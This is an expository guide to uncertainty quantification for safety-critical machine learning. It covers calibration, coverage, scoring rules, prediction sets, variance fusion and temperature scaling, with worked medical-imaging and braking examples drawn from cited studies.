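# Choosing an uncertainty quantification method for safety-critical machine learning

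## What does it mean for a model to be uncertain, and what is a guarantee?

Uncertainty quantification means attaching a statement to a prediction of how wrong it may be. In machine learning, the prediction comes from a model, usually a neural network, fitted to labelled examples. The statement matters most in medicine, driving and engineering, where a person or a control system acts on the output and a mistake can injure someone. Much of the vocabulary is older than modern neural networks and comes from meteorology, where statisticians had to work out how to grade a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain.

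The difficulty begins with the fact that a network returns an answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. A classifier, meaning a network that chooses among classes, computes one raw number z per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive fractions that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These scores sum to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't make them match how often the network is right. It also has no option for "none of the above". *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a zip-code reader that is shown a bug splattered across the page and still has to spread its scores over the ten digits.

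A network's largest softmax value is often well above its accuracy. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two photographs that a strong image classifier got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 88%. Other confidence measures can fail too. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, asked eight vision-language models questions about medical images and measured confidence by the agreement among 20 sampled answers. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average confidence of 94% but an accuracy of 61%, and the gap was at least 19 percentage points for all eight models.

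*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by an ever larger factor drives the softmax value of the leading class towards 1. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, so the network is linear within each of a finite number of regions. As the factor grows, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the logits change in proportion to the factor, and the gaps between them widen without limit. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum.

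### Score, set and variance

Suppose a scan reader sorts medical scans into benign, suspicious and malignant, and a braking estimator predicts, in metres, how far a car will travel before it stops. Either system can output its uncertainty in more than one form.

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that the system gives as the probability that its prediction is right, such as "benign, 0.67". The braking estimator can attach a score to a yes-or-no claim, such as "the car stops within 47 m, 0.95". A prediction set is a list of labels, or an interval of values, meant to contain the true answer with a stated probability. For the scan it might be {benign, suspicious}, and for the car 36 to 48 m. Predictive variance is the expected squared distance between the true value and the predicted mean for a given input. An estimate of 42 m with a variance of 9 m² has a standard deviation of 3 m.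 Converting this to an interval requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. If they are normally distributed, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations, which gives an interval of 36.1 to 47.9 m.

Variance works for a quantity measured in metres but not for class labels, because there is no distance between "benign" and "malignant" to square. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a general definition that covers both cases. The user chooses a loss that reflects the consequences of a wrong answer, and the uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any answer can achieve under current beliefs. With squared error, the best answer is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance. With a logarithmic loss on probabilities, the best answer is the full distribution, and its expected loss is the entropy, which measures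 how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. On this view, two users with different stakes may rightly measure the uncertainty of the same prediction differently.

### Noise in the data and ignorance of the model

A model that reads medical scans can be uncertain for two reasons. First, some benign and malignant lesions look alike at the scanner's resolution, and more scans of the same kind will not separate them. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. Second, the training data may include only a dozen examples of a rare tumour, so many different models fit them equally well. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and can be reduced with more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give even odds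 in both cases, but could resolve the uncertainty about the word with a dictionary.

A single probability doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome or from a lack of knowledge. The probability of heads is 1/2 for a coin known to be fair, but it is also 1/2 for a coin of unknown bias if every possible bias is equally likely. The distinction matters when the user can refuse the answer, postpone it, or collect more data instead of accepting it.

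Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on which inputs the model's designer chose to record. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variance of the outcome among cases with the same input x, and counts everything else as epistemic. For example, a car travelling at 80 km/h needs roughly 30 m to stop on dry asphalt and 50 m on wet. If the braking estimator receives only speed and vehicle mass, that 20 m spread is aleatoric, and data from more drives of the same kind will not remove it. Adding a road friction sensor would remove most of it. However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty goes up. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly call the split "a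 modeling convention".

Researchers disagree about what the epistemic part of uncertainty is. *Position* (2025), a critique of the distinction, sets out rival definitions. Suppose that training has ruled out all models but two, one of which gives a lesion a 0% chance of being malignant and the other 100%. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the surviving models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that survive. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that the most popular formula for separating the two parts only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and can be far off. Once the model and its inputs are fixed, a developer can still ask whether more scans would reduce the error or whether that would take a better scanner.

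### Calibration, coverage, sharpness and ranking

"Good uncertainty estimates" can mean at least four things. One is that scores are calibrated, which means they match observed frequencies, so 80% of the predictions scored 0.8 are right. In symbols, P(right | score = s) = s for every s. The expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, groups predictions with similar scores and averages the gap between score and accuracy, weighting each group by its size.

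Coverage, the corresponding idea for sets, is the share of cases in which the set C(X) contains the true answer Y. The user chooses a miscoverage rate α, the largest share of misses to allow, and requires P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. This is marginal coverage, an average over all cases. Coverage is conditional when the same bound holds for a given input, class or group, which is closer to what a patient wants to know about her own scan.

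Sharpness is how narrow the outputs are. Short intervals, small sets and probabilities near 0 or 1 are all sharp. Measuring sharpness requires only the predictions, while measuring calibration or coverage also requires the outcomes. Ranking is good when errors get higher uncertainty than correct answers. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

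A model can easily have one of these properties without the others. Suppose that of 1,000 scans, 700 are benign, 200 suspicious and 100 malignant, and that a model ignores the image and reports probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 every time. It always answers "benign" with a score of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it misses every malignant tumour, and its AUROC is 0.5 because all its scores are equal. Prediction sets can mislead in the same way. If the model always outputs the set {benign, suspicious}, its marginal coverage is exactly 90%, but the set never contains the right answer for a patient with cancer.

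Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, made the same point by simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number μ, representing the current weather, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then drew an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and forecast that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster always issued the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Both passed the standard calibration check, which is whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. They differed only in width, with a 90% interval about 3.3 units long for the ideal forecaster and 4.7 for the climatological one. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring the narrowest of the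 calibrated forecasts. Calibration comes first because a narrow forecast that is wrong misleads more than a wide one.

A model can also rank its answers well without being calibrated. A classifier that scores all its correct answers 0.60 and all its errors 0.55 ranks them perfectly, but its scores are wrong as probabilities. *ADD-Net+* (2026) reports that a network for staging Alzheimer's disease from MRI gave scores mostly above 0.80 to its 861 correct test answers and mostly between 0.40 and 0.80 to its 99 errors. The paper notes that this separation does not guarantee calibration, and the calibration error was 0.084. Good ranking is still useful because it lets a hospital choose which cases to pass to a doctor. The medical image model in *MedJev* (2026) was right on 62% of all test cases and on 93% of the 14.4% about which it was most confident. If a hospital relied on the model only for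 those cases, clinicians would have to read the other 85.6%.

Calibration can improve without any change in how well a model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Byun and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which passes each score through a fitted logistic curve, to the confidence that models stated in words. On open-ended questions, the calibration error fell from 0.419 to 0.042, averaged over the mid-sized models. The AUROC, which measures separation, did not change. It could not have changed, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and a curve that always rises preserves that order.

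### Scoring rules and the division of the data

A proper scoring rule measures calibration and sharpness together. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q minimizes their expected penalty by stating q. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier's 1950 quadratic score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the chance of malignancy is 0.1, the expected Brier score is 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p², which is lowest at p = 0.1. The absolute error |p − y| is not proper, though it looks just as reasonable. Its expected value in this example is 0.1 + 0.8p, so a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting zero risk.

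The negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log p(y), is the proper rule that most classifiers minimise in training. It is low when the model gave high probability, or density, to the outcome. The reader that always reports the base rates has an average NLL of 0.80, while one that always gave the true class 0.9 would have 0.11. Networks trained on a proper rule still come out overconfident because propriety concerns the expected penalty over the whole population, while training uses a finite sample. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that minimising the NLL recovers the true distribution if the model family contains it and the data are plentiful. On a finite sample, a large network can keep lowering its training loss by pushing scores towards 1 on examples whose labels it has already fitted.

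For this reason developers divide labelled data into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, adjust scores or set thresholds on a separate calibration set, and measure the result on a test set used in neither step. Calibrating on training cases would fit the adjustment to the network's performance on examples it has already seen, which can differ from its performance on new ones. Testing on calibration cases would make the adjustment look better than it is. Different files from the same underlying case must also stay together, so two scans of one patient belong in the same part. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) fitted their adjustments on a tenth of a standard image validation set. When they later tested on blurred and otherwise corrupted copies of that set, they left out the copies of the calibration images.

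### Three grades of assurance

The word "guarantee" covers claims of very different strength. The strongest is a finite-sample theorem, which holds for the number of cases available and for any model, good or bad. It relies on assumptions about the data, typically that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, as it is for independent draws from one source. Rudner and Toner object that the situations in which people most want a warning, such as a new hospital or the first snowfall, are the ones that break this assumption, often without any visible sign. They are right, and the theorem does not apply in those situations. It still has an advantage where the assumption holds, because engineers can change how they sample calibration cases.

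A weaker kind of guarantee holds only if the model is right. The interval of 36.1 to 47.9 m has 95% coverage if the errors are normal and the predicted mean and variance are correct. If a tyre occasionally meets ice, the interval may miss the true value far more than 5% of the time, and the output will not show it. Exact Bayesian inference, which weights every candidate model by its fit to the data and its prior plausibility, also gives a guarantee that depends on the model being right. It is computationally infeasible for modern networks, and the approximations that replace it lose the guarantee.

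The weakest grade is an observed regularity, meaning that a method did well in past experiments. Even a finding supported by many studies may not hold for newer models or different data. Early studies of deep networks found them overconfident, and many later ones agreed. Hekler and colleagues then tested newer image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and found them underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older and less accurate Vision Transformer. On four sets of medical images, however, ConvNeXt was the better calibrated of the two, so a developer who relied on the ImageNet result to choose a model for reading scans would have chosen the worse-calibrated one.

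### The five methods

Five methods produce most of the scores, sets and variances in use. Temperature scaling divides a trained classifier's logits by a single number, chosen on the calibration set, before the softmax. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network repeatedly on the same input at prediction time, switching off random parts on each pass, and measures how much the answers vary. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and combines their predictions. Heteroscedastic regression trains a network to output both a mean and a variance for each input. Conformal prediction gives each calibration case a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction. It then uses these scores to decide which answers belong in the prediction set for a new case.

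## Which decisions need a score, which a set and which a variance?

A developer's choice among these methods depends first on what will use the output. A doctor deciding on a biopsy and a filter merging two sensor readings use it in different calculations, so an output that suits one can be useless to the other.

### Weighing costs takes a probability

Suppose that a lesion is either benign or malignant, and that a missed cancer costs 99 times as much as a needless biopsy. Let a needless biopsy cost 1, and let p be the probability of malignancy. A biopsy is needless only if the lesion is benign, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Leaving the lesion alone has an expected cost of 99p. Biopsy is therefore the cheaper choice when

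1 − p < 99p, which means p > 1/100.

In general, the threshold is the loss from a needless biopsy divided by the sum of the losses from a needless biopsy and a missed cancer. A hospital that judges a missed cancer to be 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, instead of 99 times, would use a threshold of 0.05 with the same model.

This rule works if p is calibrated. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) restates a known result that, when forecasts are calibrated, no rule based on them gives a better average outcome than acting as if each forecast were true. The result requires calibration of the whole list of class probabilities, so a score for the top label alone is not enough when there are more than two classes. For example, if the three-class scan reader outputs only "benign, 0.67", the remaining 0.33 could be split in any way between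 suspicious and malignant, so the probability of malignancy could be anything from 0 to 0.33.

The probability also has to be accurate near the threshold. If 2% of the lesions scored 0.005 are malignant, following the rule means not biopsying any lesion with that score, at an expected loss of 1.98 per lesion, compared with 0.98 for a biopsy. An error of 0.015 in that range would barely change the expected calibration error, which is averaged over all scores.

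A 90% prediction set can't replace p. If a lesion has a true probability of 0.05 of being malignant, the set {benign} contains the truth with probability 0.95, so a 90% set may well omit "malignant". But 0.05 is five times the biopsy threshold, and the expected loss is 4.95 without a biopsy and 0.95 with one. A 99% set would solve the problem if its coverage held for each patient, because it could then omit "malignant" only when the probability of malignancy was at most 0.01. Marginal coverage doesn't guarantee that limit for any one patient.

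### Being safe for every listed outcome takes a set

A planner that must stop a car before an obstacle can act on an interval for the stopping distance. If the interval is 36 to 48 m, the planner starts braking at least 48 m away and doesn't need the relative likelihood of 40 m and 45 m.

Kiyani and colleagues worked out when this kind of caution is the best policy. Their user has a utility u(a, y) for taking action a when the truth is y. For each input x the user picks an action a(x) and a floor ν(x), a level of utility that the action should reach. The floors must hold in all but a share α of cases:

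P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Subject to that, the user wants the floors to be as high as possible on average. In finance this goal goes by the name of value at risk. A user who knows only a prediction set C(x) with marginal coverage 1 − α should choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is best:

a(x) = argmax_a min_{y ∈ C(x)} u(a, y).

This max-min rule meets the constraint because the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the utility is at least the worst value in the set. Kiyani and colleagues prove that for α below 0.5 no other rule does better in the worst case over all data distributions consistent with the coverage guarantee. They also prove that a risk-averse user of this kind loses nothing by receiving a set instead of the full distribution, if the set was designed for that user's utilities. The designer therefore has to know the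 utilities in advance, and a hospital with different priorities would need different sets. The version for finite calibration data also assumes exchangeability.

One experiment tested the idea on chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity, with four possible actions and utilities from 0 to 10. For the set {normal, COVID-19}, the worst-case utilities are 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for further testing, so the rule selects further testing. A policy that maximised expected utility with calibrated probabilities took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. The set-based policy reduced this to below 10% at α = 0.02, and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

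The utilities explain part of this large difference. In the utility table, taking no action on a COVID-19 patient scores 8 points less than testing, and testing a healthy person scores 6 points less than taking no action. If a patient can only be healthy or have COVID-19, no action has the higher expected utility once the probability of "normal" passes 8/14, or 0.57. A hospital that finds so many missed cases intolerable could keep the probabilities and raise the penalty for a miss.

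Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, did raise it, multiplying the losses from the worst mismatches by ten. The average loss of the max-min policy then climbed steeply at larger α, while acting on calibrated probabilities still gave the lowest average loss. The trouble is that the max-min rule ignores everything outside the set, including outcomes that are rare and disastrous. If a share α of the probability may lie outside, the worst-case expected loss of an action is

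L = L_in + α · max(0, L_out − L_in),

where L_in and L_out are its largest losses inside and outside the set. For the set {benign} at α = 0.1, leaving the lesion alone has L = 0 + 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, and a biopsy has L = 1. The max-min rule compares only 0 with 1 and leaves the lesion alone.

The corrected rule avoids that mistake, but it orders a biopsy for every possible 90% set, so the set no longer affects the decision. The set {benign} would justify leaving the lesion alone only if α were below 1/99. The derivation also assumes coverage conditional on the input, which standard conformal sets do not have, so the case for using the rule with them is empirical. In a toy driving experiment on street images, Wang and Dobriban applied both rules to the same standard sets, and the corrected rule gave lower losses once α reached 0.03.

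Another weakness of the max-min guarantee is that it averages over actions, so a policy could meet it overall and still fail too often when it chooses surgery. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) gives a method whose guarantee holds separately for each action, provided the list of actions is finite. On the chest X-rays at α = 0.05, its sets contained 3.37 of the four labels on average, against 3.25 for the earlier method. Sets this large can help someone choose an action, but a radiologist would learn almost nothing about the diagnosis from them.

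Both methods also assume that the action does not change the outcome. This holds for a diagnosis but not for a stopping distance, which depends on how hard the car brakes. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the max-min rule to outcomes that depend on the action by giving each action its own set. The planner then compares the worst stopping distance under gentle braking with the worst under full braking.

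### Merging estimates takes a variance

Suppose that two sensors on the same car estimate its stopping distance. One gives 40 m with a variance of 6 m², the other 44 m with a variance of 2 m². If the errors average zero and are uncorrelated, a weighted average with weight w on the first estimate has variance

6w² + 2(1 − w)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 12w = 4(1 − w), so w = 1/4. The general rule is to weight each estimate by one over its variance. The merged estimate is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 44 = 43 m, and its variance is 1/(1/6 + 1/2) = 1.5 m², lower than either sensor's. The rule doesn't require normally distributed errors.

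The merging formula requires accurate variances. Suppose the first sensor understates its standard deviation by a factor of three, and so reports a variance of 2/3 instead of 6. Its weight rises from 1/4 to 3/4, and the merged estimate falls to 41 m. The formula now gives a variance of 0.5, but the true variance of this average is 0.75² × 6 + 0.25² × 2 = 3.5. The planner gets a distance 2 m shorter than the correct merger would give, with a stated variance seven times too small. Using the second sensor alone would have given a smaller true variance, 2.

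Correlated errors cause a similar problem even when both variances are correct. If a wet patch causes errors in both sensors with a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the 43 m estimate is 2.15 m², which is higher than the 2 m² of the second sensor alone.

Intervals are a poor substitute for variances here. If the errors are normal, the 90% intervals for the two sensors run from 36.0 to 44.0 m and from 41.7 to 46.3 m. A planner could keep only the overlap, 41.7 to 44.0 m, but each interval can miss the true value 10% of the time, so the overlap is only guaranteed to contain it at least 80% of the time. If the sensors disagree strongly, the intervals may not overlap.

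### What people do with a set

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each person did one of three labelling tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, judging the emotion in Reddit comments, or classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. Within each task, 50 people worked unaided, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told participants what that coverage was.

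| Task | Model alone | Average set size | Gain over no help (d) | Gain over top three (d) | p-value against top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 20 classes | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Comments, 10 classes | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Names, 20 classes | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0008 |

Here d is the difference in mean accuracy divided by the standard deviation between participants. On the comments task, people given conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given the top three labels. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only on the names task. Sets helped most when they held a single label. In a follow-up on the comments task with larger sets, averaging 2.77 labels, accuracy was 56.9%. The researchers replaced one dataset and changed the statistical test after preregistering, but the results were in the same direction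 on all three tasks.

The trial is good evidence that a set of varying size beats a fixed list of three. It doesn't show that a set beats a score, because no group saw the model's probabilities. It also doesn't show that people should make the final choice, since on comments and names the model alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. The participants were members of the public, so we can only guess at the effect on doctors.

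Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found less favourable results in another preregistered online experiment. On easy images, people with prediction sets did no better, and sometimes worse, than people who saw the model's top prediction or its top few. Sets had some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when they were small. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, put that advantage at only 4 percentage points over a list of top labels with their softmax scores.

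Hullman and colleagues doubt, more basically, that anyone can say how a person who wants the best average outcome should use a set, because it lists labels without indicating which are more credible. In their example, labels A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the 95% set is {B, C}. One user might split 0.95 between B and C in proportion to their priors, giving them 0.63 and 0.32, and leave 0.05 for A. Another might assign 0.5 each to B and C and zero to A. If A is a cancer with a biopsy threshold of 0.01, the first user orders a biopsy and the second does not. Neither rule is sound, because even the first user treats average coverage as if it applied to this particular set.

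Hospitals usually keep a doctor in charge because the doctor may know something that the model doesn't. Hullman and colleagues point out that a probability calibrated on the scan alone can then be wrong for the patient. The doctor can at least update a probability. Suppose the model gives a 0.005 chance of malignancy, and the patient has a symptom four times as common with malignant lesions as with benign ones. If the symptom is independent of the scan given the diagnosis, the odds rise fourfold and the probability becomes about 0.02, which is high enough for a biopsy. The set {benign} has no number to update, but a set may still be useful as a checklist. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous.

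A simpler use of uncertainty is to withhold doubtful predictions. A later study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), compared the decisions of 259 clinicians without AI, with all of its predictions, and with potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding reduced the overall harm from following bad advice, but clinicians missed more cases (false negatives). The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, which no deployed system could do. Without them, a hospital relying on confidence scores would probably withhold some good advice and show some bad advice.

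### Converting one form into another

A full predictive distribution, which gives a probability for every class or every stopping distance, can be used to compute a score, a set or a variance. Reconstructing the distribution from any one of these requires an assumption.

| From | To | Added assumption | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | Set | The probabilities are right for each input | How likely each label is |
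| Top score | Probability of another class | How the remainder divides, unless there are only two classes | None beyond what the top score already omits |
| Set | Class probabilities | How probability divides inside and outside the set | None, but the numbers come from the assumption |
| Full distribution | Mean and variance | None | The shape, including separate peaks |
| Mean and variance | Interval, or score for a claim | The shape of the error distribution | The variance, if the user sees only the result |
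| Interval | Variance | The shape, including how far off the misses are | The stated coverage |

The braking estimator shows how much these assumptions matter. With a mean of 42 m and a variance of 9 m², the limit of 47 m is 1.67 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution gives a score of 0.95 for "the car stops within 47 m", and a distribution with heavier tails would give a different score. Similarly, a 95% interval of 36 to 48 m implies a variance of about 9 m² if the errors are normal. If the other 5% of stops happen on ice and take 80 m, the interval still has 95% coverage, but the variance is at least 48 m², wherever in the interval the other stops fall. A fusion filter that assumed normal errors would then give this estimate more than five times the weight justified by its actual variance.

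Reducing a distribution to its variance can also mislead. If the road is equally likely to be dry or wet, and a car needs 30 m to stop when it is dry and 50 m when it is wet, the stopping distance has a mean of 40 m and a variance of 100 m². A planner that assumed a normal distribution would calculate a 95% interval extending to almost 60 m, although the car never needs more than 50 m.

A system with several users should store the full distribution where the model produces one, and compute each output from it separately. It should also store any conformal set, because the coverage guarantee applies only to the set, not to the probabilities used to build it.

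## What can temperature scaling do for a confidence score?

Weighing a needless biopsy against a missed cancer takes a probability that matches observed frequencies, and a network's softmax scores often don't. Temperature scaling is the cheapest common repair. It leaves the trained network as it is and divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

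Suppose the scan reader gives a scan logits of 4 for benign, 2 for suspicious and 0 for malignant. At T = 1, which is the ordinary softmax, the scores are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together, and one below 1 spreads them out, so the top score rises to 0.98 at T = 0.5. The largest logit stays the largest whatever T is, so the predicted class is "benign" in all three cases and the network's accuracy cannot change.

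### Fitting the temperature

The developer picks the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the calibration set. Suppose 100 calibration scans all have the logits above, and 67 of them are benign, 24 suspicious and 9 malignant. The average NLL is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.83 at T = 2. It is lowest very close to T = 2, where the scores match the observed shares.

Logits differ from case to case in real calibration data, but setting the derivative of the NLL to zero still gives a condition for the best T. At that T, the average logit of the true class equals the average of Σ p_i z_i, which is the true-class logit expected if the scores were correct probabilities. In the example, the true classes have an average logit of 3.16, but the scores at T = 1 imply 3.70, so the network is overconfident and T has to rise. The NLL is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search finds the minimum.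 *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the method for calibrating networks, reports that the search took about ten iterations and a fraction of a second.

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within one input. With three or more classes, it can still change which of two inputs has the higher top score, though with two classes it cannot. For example, when T rises from 1 to 2, the top score of a scan with logits 2, 0 and −8 falls from 0.88 to 0.73, while that of a scan with logits 2.8, 0 and 0 falls from 0.89 to 0.67. Softening the scores lowers the second scan's top score more because that scan has two strong competing classes and the first has only one. If a hospital sends its least confident cases to a doctor, a new temperature can therefore change which cases are sent.

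### Older networks and newer ones

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on image and text classifiers of the time, most of which had an expected calibration error of 4% to 10%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it reduced the error of a 110-layer ResNet, a widely used type of network, from 16.5% to 1.3%. On ImageNet, it reduced the error of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. It did not improve a classifier of Reuters news articles, whose error was already below 1%.

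More flexible corrections did no better on the whole. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own weight, also reached a calibration error of 1.3% on CIFAR-100, with nearly equal weights. Matrix scaling lets every logit influence every other. With 100 classes, it had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 calibration images, and the same ResNet's calibration error rose to 25.5%. These networks were apparently overconfident by much the same factor everywhere, which is the only fault a single temperature can fix. The overconfidence may have developed late in training, when the share of wrong test answers in one CIFAR-100 run fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL got worse.

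That finding dates from 2017, and later networks behave differently. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found that some recent families, including Vision Transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. The advantage remained after the researchers fitted a temperature to every model. The amount of pretraining data did not explain it, since a 300-fold increase had no consistent effect on calibration.

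The still newer networks that Hekler and colleagues found underconfident on ImageNet need a temperature below 1. Scaling cut calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and from 0.038 to 0.021 for the older Vision Transformer, but barely helped the Swin Transformer. By contrast, Dabah and Tirer (2024) fitted temperatures between 1.02 and 1.80 to six networks of older design in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*. A developer can't assume that a published model's temperature will suit their own model, or even that the right temperature will be on the same side of 1.

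*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a finished network. Its simplicity is hard to dispute, but whether it is the most effective method depends on the data. Hekler and colleagues got better results on ImageNet from two methods that fit a flexible curve to the scores. On their four medical datasets, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable, though the gains were large only for skin lesions. The flexible curves were probably less reliable on the medical data because they need more calibration cases than a hospital usually has; the breast ultrasound dataset, for example, contained only 780 images.

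### How the calibration error depends on the bins

All these comparisons rest on the expected calibration error, the weighted average gap between score and accuracy over groups of similar scores. The groups are called bins. If bin b holds n_b of the n test cases, the formula is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − mean score_b|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 scans.

| Score range | Cases | Mean score | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
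|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 300 | 0.85 | 270 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.95 | 340 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.040 |

The last column adds up to a calibration error of 0.070. Merging the top two bins reduces it to 0.040 without changing any score or outcome. The scores between 0.8 and 0.9 were too low and those above 0.9 were too high, so the errors partly cancel in the merged bin, which has a mean score of 0.907 and an accuracy of 0.871.

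Using many narrow bins creates the opposite problem. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and all its scores are close to 0.8. With 1,000 cases in 10 bins, the accuracy in each bin will differ from 0.8 by about 0.03 by chance, and with 100 bins by about 0.10. These differences inflate the measured calibration error. The inflation is usually smaller for more accurate models, which can distort comparisons. Minderer and colleagues plotted calibration error against accuracy for one family of networks and found that the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

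Published figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same bins and similar sample sizes. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of cases. A developer can also report the NLL and the Brier score, which need no bins. Both depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so a better value does not by itself show better calibration. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also checking the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 in the table.

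### What one number cannot repair

In the earlier example, 67 of the 100 scans with logits 4, 2 and 0 were benign. Suppose 50 of those scans came from a new scanner and 50 from an old one, and that 43 of the new scanner's images were benign but only 24 of the old scanner's. The fitted temperature is still about 2, and every scan still gets a score of 0.67. The calibration error over the whole set is almost zero, but the score is 19 percentage points too low for the new scanner and 19 points too high for the old one. No single temperature can fix both errors, because the logits are identical. A separate temperature for each scanner would help, if the system records which scanner took the image and the developer has enough calibration cases from each. The same goes for errors that differ by class.

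Temperature scaling also adds no information about unfamiliar inputs. It uses only the logits, so if a strange image produces the same logits as an ordinary one, both images get the same score. It also doesn't fix the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data, where their logits grow without limit. Dividing the logits by 2 only means the input has to move further before the score approaches 1. A temperature fitted at one hospital may be wrong at another.

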